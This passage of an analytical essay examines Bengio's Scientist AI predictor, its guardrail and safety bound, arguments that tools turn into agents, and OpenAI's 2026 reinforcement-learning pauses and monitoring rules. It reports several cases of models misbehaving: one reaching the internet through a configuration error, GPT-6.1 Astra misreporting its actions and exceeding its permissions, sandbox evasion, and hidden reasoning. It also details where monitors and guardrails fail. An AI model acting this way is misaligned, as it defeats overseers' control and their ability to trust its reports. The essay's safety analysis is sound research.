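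In this design, a program first sorts the training data into facts and claims and marks the two differently. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else counts as a claim, which the program stores with its source and date. If a doctor wrote in 2025 that drug B is useless, the training data records only that the doctor wrote it.

During training, the predictor also has to estimate whether drug B really is useless, because that is one possible explanation of what the doctor wrote. A user can later ask whether the drug works, rather than what a doctor would say. Separating what someone wrote from what is true should also keep the predictor from picking up human aims. "I don't want to be switched off" goes into the data as something a particular author wrote, so the predictor has to explain the sentence instead of learning to produce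 it.

For this reason, Bengio and colleagues would not build the predictor from an existing language model. They also claim that the predictor would keep all of a language model's predictive power, because someone could recover ordinary next-word prediction by asking it suitable questions. If they are right, anyone could still use the predictor to imitate humans by asking those questions.

Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data would consist of claims, so the predictor would get little direct training on facts about politics or personal life. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn such facts anyway, because one fact often explains many claims from unrelated sources. They describe this as an assumption that would need testing in any real system. The assumption seems safer for the shape of the Earth than for subjects on which most sources make the same mistake.

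### Training that ignores consequences

The next requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed outputs never influence which model is selected. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and the procedure that ruined the bank, in which developers kept whichever version proved most accurate after release. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run.

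The formal definition uses a relabelling σ of future outcomes that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ:

*P*(σ*Q*′ | σ*Q*) = *P*(*Q*′ | *Q*)

*Q* is the predictor before a training step, and *Q*′ is the predictor after it. If training treated a predictor differently after the swap, it would favour one of two equally likely futures.

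Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the symmetry excludes with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, partly in response to the published forecast. A predictor with the symmetry must push the number in opposite directions at 3 and −3. It therefore can't steer the number towards 5, because that would require pushing up from both. But it can steer the number towards 0 by pushing down from 3 and up from −3. They acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse.

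They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a half-trained predictor will inevitably make asymmetric errors. Even so, a company would struggle to meet this requirement. If it withdrew the versions that customers disliked and developed the others further, it would be selecting predictors by their effects, even if its training code did not.

### The guardrail

The predictor's answers pass through a guardrail, a piece of scaffold code that can withhold them. Designers first specify a harmful event *H*. For each answer, the code asks the predictor how likely *H* is if the answer goes out, and how likely if it does not. It compares the two in log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]:

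increase in risk = logit *P*(*H* | release) − logit *P*(*H* | withhold)

The code counts a negative result as zero and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. In the bank example, *H* is the bank's failure, which has a probability of 8 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing 99 per cent raises the log-odds by about 7.0, while publishing 5 per cent lowers them. With α at 0.5, the code withholds the 99 per cent forecast and releases the harmless 5 per cent one.

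Risks that are each too small to reach the threshold can add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, and the increases added together, a probability of 0.1 per cent would rise to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the total risk from even an ideal predictor's answers stays acceptable. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which would be wrong if a hospital urgently needed the answer.

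The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. If these are too low in the wrong places, the harmful answers go out.

### The safety bound

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. An ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data makes the comparison. The theorem states that, at every step of training:

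*P*(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

To define the two factors, we sort all the predictors that random initial weights could produce into narrow bands by training loss.

- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band.

The chance of a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance that training lands in a band times the fraction of predictors in that band that are dangerous. That fraction is never more than *C*_bad × *R*_shell, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the chance of a dangerous predictor can't exceed *C*_bad × *R*_shell either. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance would be at most one in a billion. If training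 could make them a trillion times more common, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

The conclusion therefore depends on the sizes of the factors. Bengio and colleagues expect *R*_shell to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot gradually damages 100 users, each of whom has a conversation with 100 safety-critical turns. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the dangerous fraction would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They expect *C*_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could concentrate on them only by accident, if they shared some feature that training favours for other reasons.

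### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The errors of a neural network are not independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has wrongly learned that slow influence on a person's mood is harmless. This mistake could produce all 10,000 misjudgements, and the dangerous fraction would then be about 10^−3. Bengio and colleagues correctly say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the example gives little reason to expect a tiny *R*_shell.

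Their reply is that so broad a mistake would contradict much of what the predictor has learned, so its loss would be higher and it would fall into a different band. But *R*_shell is the largest fraction in any band, so moving dangerous predictors to a worse band does not reduce it. An appendix handles this better by treating each band separately. In a band *B*, the dangerous fraction after training is at most:

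exp(*K* + *K*₀ + ln *N* − *d*Ψ)

- *K* measures how well the features that influence training happen to identify dangerous predictors.
- *K*₀ measures how far the random initial weights already favour them.
- *N* is the number of different patterns of error that would cause the harm.
- *d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how much rarer each of these makes the harmful patterns.

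Since *d* is about as large as the number of possible questions, the last term should far outweigh the others. However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it can shrink sharply if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. A mistaken belief about slow influence could be such an error if few training questions concern it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give weight to safety-relevant questions, but this helps only with harms that someone thought to include.

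Nobody can calculate either factor directly, and the 2026 paper suggests some experiments but reports none. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though the claim could still be false if the search found none. A cheaper experiment would be to retrain an existing language model on data that separates facts from claims, and see whether it becomes more accurate and safer.

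The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the assumption about *C*_bad. With unlimited computing power, the predictor's answers approach the ideal Bayesian ones, so if those are safe with the guardrail in place, the predictor is too. This result does not cover the imperfect predictors that people could build.

### Hidden goals and the line between predictor and agent

A predictor might contain an agent that answers honestly except when a false answer would serve its goal. A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents. Hubinger and colleagues describe a standard example in which a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of the vault in front of the camera. A model that predicts only what the camera shows will predict a diamond, even if it internally represents the theft correctly.

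Scientist AI is supposed to reduce this problem because users can ask whether the diamond is there instead of what the camera shows. The predictor also has to state the intermediate claims behind an answer and assign each a probability, so a false conclusion should contradict the claims behind it. Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem, since some of what a network represents may not be expressible in words. They argue that a hidden agent would still need a coordinated pattern of errors, which the bound makes unlikely. This argument is no stronger than the case for sparsity. The assumption of independence is also particularly unsuitable here, because goal-directed search is a compact way to produce coordinated errors.

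Other critics reject the sharp distinction between predictors and agents. A commenter on the announcement of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives the example of an AI that classifies chess moves by quality. In the commenter's view, the same model becomes an agent once someone labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". The commenter adds that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, and that a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing.

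The chess example, like the drug-ordering program that used an unchanged forecasting model, shows that agency belongs to the whole program. But two models with the same kind of output can still differ in how training selected them. According to a reply under the same announcement, the danger this creates is a matter of degree. A system is more likely to become a dangerous agent if its training depends on outcomes, if those outcomes come late, if it exchanges information with the world rapidly, and if its outputs must act through much of the world to affect its score. A model trained to raise a company's share price over several years would be at one extreme, and a model scored directly on its answers would be at the other. Current language models trained with reinforcement learning lie in between. This claim is easier to defend than a sharp line between safe and dangerous models, but it implies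 only that training without reward lowers the risk, not that it guarantees safety.

Rival models of the world remain a difficulty. Once the designers have fixed the data and the prior probabilities, every question in theory has a single ideal answer. But with limited computing power, many imperfect predictors are possible, and the argument again depends on how few of them are dangerous.

### Adding a reward to a safe predictor

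Even if the bound holds, it applies only to a predictor that answers questions behind a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, deliberately misleading questions, interactions among several predictors, agents built on the predictor, and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. They also set out requirements for the program that sorts facts from claims, but they don't supply the program.

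The exclusion of uncoordinated mistakes matters a great deal once someone puts the predictor inside a forecast-and-choose loop. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million. A person who asks about a few plans a day will probably never encounter one, but a loop that compares a million plans for each decision will encounter about one each time, and will carry it out whenever its predicted reward is the highest. The theorem relies on harmful errors being scattered, but a search for reward can find and combine them.

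Bengio's claim that such a predictor could become an agent with safety guarantees comes from newer research that extends the design, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. Critics doubt that the approach would be so sound in practice. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such an agent, so it can't settle the matter. A narrower claim still holds at run time, which is that the predictor remains as honest as it was because the loop doesn't change its weights.

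Attaching the reward during training removes that protection too. Bengio and colleagues state that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions brings back the selection pressure their design is meant to exclude. Suppose the company from the complaints example trained the predictor, with its guardrail, to reduce complaints. If a version underestimated the harm of removing the complaint form, the guardrail would allow that action more often and the version would earn more reward. Training would then favour errors that the bound assumes are accidental, and *C*_bad could grow until the bound excluded nothing.

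The company could keep an untouched copy of the predictor as the guardrail and train only a second copy to act. But the guardrail would then have to judge proposals from an agent rewarded in training for getting them approved. Such an agent could make deliberately misleading proposals, which are among the cases the theorem doesn't cover.

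## Whether developers would leave the reward out

The last premise of the conversion argument is that somebody will turn the predictor into an agent, at which point LawZero's design would no longer protect people. Gwern gives two reasons to expect this: agents don't have to wait for people, and systems that choose their own data and computations learn better than systems that don't.

### The cost of waiting for a person

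Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one step of a process. If the step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose the drug-ordering program takes 90 minutes to compare drugs for a patient, and a doctor then takes 10 minutes to check the order. Removing the doctor makes *p* 0.1 and *s* infinite, so the hospital processes orders 1.11 times as fast. The gain is much larger once the program is faster.

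| Program's time | Doctor's time | Total with the doctor | Speed-up from removing the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1.11 times |
| 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 0.9 minutes | 10 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 12.1 times |

The doctor works at the same speed throughout, but by the last row the doctor's check takes more than nine-tenths of the total time. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of a firm's delay, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast without removing the overseer.

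Speed matters less in a hospital, because a patient who needs a week to recover gains little from an order that arrives ten minutes earlier. The value of a doctor's check there depends on the mistakes it catches. In a hypothetical case, a check costs $30 of the doctor's time and a bad order costs the hospital $50,000. If the doctor catches one bad order in 1,000, each check saves $50 on average, so the hospital keeps paying for the checks. If a better model makes only one bad order in 10,000, each check saves $5, and the hospital stops paying for them. This calculation leaves out harm that the hospital doesn't have to pay for, which would be nearly all the harm in a catastrophe.

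People can also make the result worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. From about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse.

All of this is a reason to let programs act without approval. Putting a scaffold around a predictor allows that without changing the predictor. Gwern's other argument is about training.

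### Learning by choosing what to learn from

Suppose researchers want to find the lowest effective dose of a drug, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test shows without error whether a dose works. If they test doses at random, they need on the order of a thousand tests to find the threshold to within 1 milligram. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, they need ten, because each test halves the range. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

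Gwern argues that the same advantage exists at every level of an AI system. A system can choose which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. Human data also has gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no record of how to recover from them. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, where it met positions that weren't in the human games.

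Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, reach a similar view from computer science and philosophy. They argue that every action is partly an experiment, because the result can contradict what the system expected. In their view, agency widens what AI systems can do and is also part of how they become more intelligent.

But most of the choices on Gwern's list are not the kind of action that could make a model dangerous. The dose-finding procedure selects its next test by a fixed rule, and a model that decides which part of a photograph to examine doesn't affect anyone. Developers could reward such choices for improving accuracy without rewarding real-world results. Gwern's argument is stronger for subjects such as business or politics, where a system can only run an experiment by doing something to people.

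### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can decide to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. So everything a tool can do is among the agent's options. If *T* is the set of policies open to a tool, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *V* the value of a policy, then:

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*

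This argument is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. For a real agent, Gwern also assumes that it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

The complaints program shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose it can either take one of the earlier 10,000 actions, which would all lead to 50 complaints a week but have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 5, or report to the manager, which reliably leads to 45. Reporting is the best policy, but the program will choose the action with the lowest forecast and get 50. About 1,600 of the actions have forecasts below 45. If the program tries one a week, and each trial corrects only the forecast for that action, it will take about 30 years to settle on reporting. A tool that could only report would do better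 from the first week.

A real agent would generalise from its failures and learn faster. But the proof guarantees that the agent catches up only if the horizon is long, which is also one of the conditions under which taking control can benefit the agent. The proof also does not address removing people. Since the agent can communicate, the best agent might leave many decisions to a person.

### The case for expecting tools

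Karnofsky expected developers to favor tools over agents. In the 2012 essay, which Gwern quotes at length, he reasoned from existing software that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". IBM's Watson, for example, had answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its leading answers with their scores and let a person choose.

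Another reply to Gwern accepts that companies will build agents and that the agents will be useful, but disputes where their intelligence comes from. It argues that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a large model to predict a fixed body of data. According to the reply, training the predictor in a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 took 99.9 per cent of the computation, and whatever turns the predictor into a useful product is a small addition.

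That is a good argument against the claim that tools must be less intelligent, but it also makes a tool look easier to convert into an agent. If a company had spent $100 million on a predictor, the attachment would cost about $100,000 at the same proportions. Anyone who obtained the predictor would have nearly everything that an agent needs.

Steven Byrnes, whose more recent case for danger by default appears above, once defended tools on safety grounds in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He assumed that people could build a safe system that only answers questions, and thought the effort was worthwhile despite the temptation to build agents. He reasoned that some more powerful and less safe design will always tempt someone, so society has to agree to stop somewhere, and it might as well stop at systems that can already give it most of the benefits.

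Stopping there would also put a technical barrier in the way of a lone actor. A rogue employee might only have to delete the restraints built into a company's agent, but would have to build the rest of the agent first if the company ran only a system that answers questions. Byrnes called this barrier "probably not that high". He put more weight on a simple rule that outsiders could check, under which an artificial general intelligence may only display pixels on a screen. In 2022 he added a note that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

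### How high the barrier is

Byrnes noted that the height of the barrier would depend on how people built the system and controlled access to it. Controlling access probably matters more than how the system is built.

| What the person has | What they can add | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a company that runs the model | A scaffold | The company's filters and monitoring, and its power to close the account |
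| A job at the company, with access to the weights | A scaffold or training by reward | Colleagues, internal controls and the need for computing power |
| Openly released weights | A scaffold or training by reward | The need for computing power, tasks and a way to score them |

A scaffold takes almost no effort to build, because a model that can write software can also write the scaffold's loop. The model's forecasts and the search for plans still limit what the resulting agent can do.

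People who could never have built the predictor can also give it small amounts of training by reward. One group of researchers trained a Mixtral model until it fell silent, and another turned a Qwen model's occasional use of a word into a constant habit. Both groups started from weights that companies had released. Training a reliable agent for long tasks takes much more work, as ROME's training showed. A lone actor could skip that work by starting from released weights that someone else had already trained to act, and ROME itself is open-source.

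The barrier might therefore stop an impulsive employee, but it would hardly slow a company or a government. Once a developer releases the weights, no one can raise the barrier again, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

The system might even suggest turning itself into an agent, as the model in the paperclip story did with its script. *Tools want to become agents* gives a general reason to expect this. The AI is one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan for almost any goal could be to turn it into an agent with that goal. Someone still has to carry out the plan, but companies have already turned models into agents without an AI suggesting it.

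### The 2012 forecast and what developers built

Karnofsky was right about the order of events. The first widely used general-purpose AI systems were chatbots built on text predictors, and a person read each answer and decided what to do with it. Developers had trained many of them by reward, but the reward measured how much people liked an answer rather than its effects.

He was wrong to expect developers to stay there. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set monitoring requirements for "all RL training and evaluations involving tools" on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A company needs such a standing rule only if this training is routine. Customers also want agents. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses were exploring or building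 them. "Exploring" could mean very little, but few of these developers had decided against agents.

Gwern's economic argument has held up better than the claim that tools would be less intelligent. Predictors trained on fixed text were far more capable than people in the 2012 debate had assumed, and developers added training by reward afterwards. Gwern's essay partly allows for this, since it calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers have used the two methods in roughly this way, first training a model on prediction to give it knowledge, then using reward to make it act on that knowledge reliably.

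Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects companies to remove people from the loop as soon as they stop contributing, and to face strong pressure to undo any restriction that keeps an AI a "mere tool". The hospital's calculations suggest that this will happen first where checks are slow and mistakes cost the company little. A company that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to keep funding the checks, and the record doesn't show that competition will remove people from every loop.

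### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI began to treat training by reward itself as dangerous, even before the resulting model was released. Right after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

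Some of the work had restarted by then under tighter controls. Automated detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company evidently values the reward more than this expense, which it could save by leaving the reward out.

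OpenAI paused reinforcement learning again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company restarted it on 1 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

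OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hopes to keep the same predictor (the base model) and train it further on reward through reinforcement learning. That fits the view that the problems arose in the later training, though the expense of replacing a base model is also a reason to keep it.

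OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) stated that frontier training should have no live internet access for now. But a model that learned to get around obstacles inside a sandbox still tends to do so when people later give it access to their computers. OpenAI therefore requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

Anthropic instead postponed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which delayed the predictor rather than the reward. According to a December report on proposals by OpenAI, Anthropic described the decision as unrelated to any security incident.

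### Rules for training by reward

OpenAI itself has proposed the most specific rules. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

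The guidelines address several of the failures behind the July attack. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. Under the guidelines, developers should use agents and human reviewers to find faulty tasks, so that training doesn't reward cheating. Developers should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. A grader that penalised suspicious reasoning could teach the model to hide it, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

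Before a training run begins, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case has to look for holes in it and write a dissent. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that each senior reviewer can veto the run, and that training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. After a serious incident, researchers should repeat parts of the training with specific elements removed to find out what caused the behaviour. Such experiments could provide the comparison that was missing after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

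Mowshowitz considers them far better than current practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. He also quotes Sean Heelan's summary of OpenAI's position as "our RL *must* occur", with incidents kept to a minimum. Heelan would reverse the priority and let a company train by reward only if it guaranteed not to interfere with anyone else's systems. This stricter rule would still leave the reward in place.

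Legal duties, as OpenAI describes them, depend mainly on what a model can do and where it is in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. Under these laws, the company assesses the risks of models it has released and, in some cases, of internal models that might get around oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities. Post-training includes reinforcement learning and methods that use no reward. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a much broader emergency order that would halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards.

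Voluntary commitments cover more of the development process. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has required safeguards during the development of any model that reaches a Critical level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. This requirement also depends on the model's capability, not on whether the developer uses a reward.

An outside check on the reward began in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will first test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential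 evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessors but argues that they will not have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and suggest basing them on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average logarithmic loss, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Such a limit would restrict how well the model predicts, and therefore the quality of the forecasts available to any agent built on it. But it would largely fail to cover the conversion of a predictor into an agent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from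 techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Training by reward can also make a model much better at acting without improving its prediction of text. A chatbot and an agent that works for months could start from the same base model, with the same perplexity.
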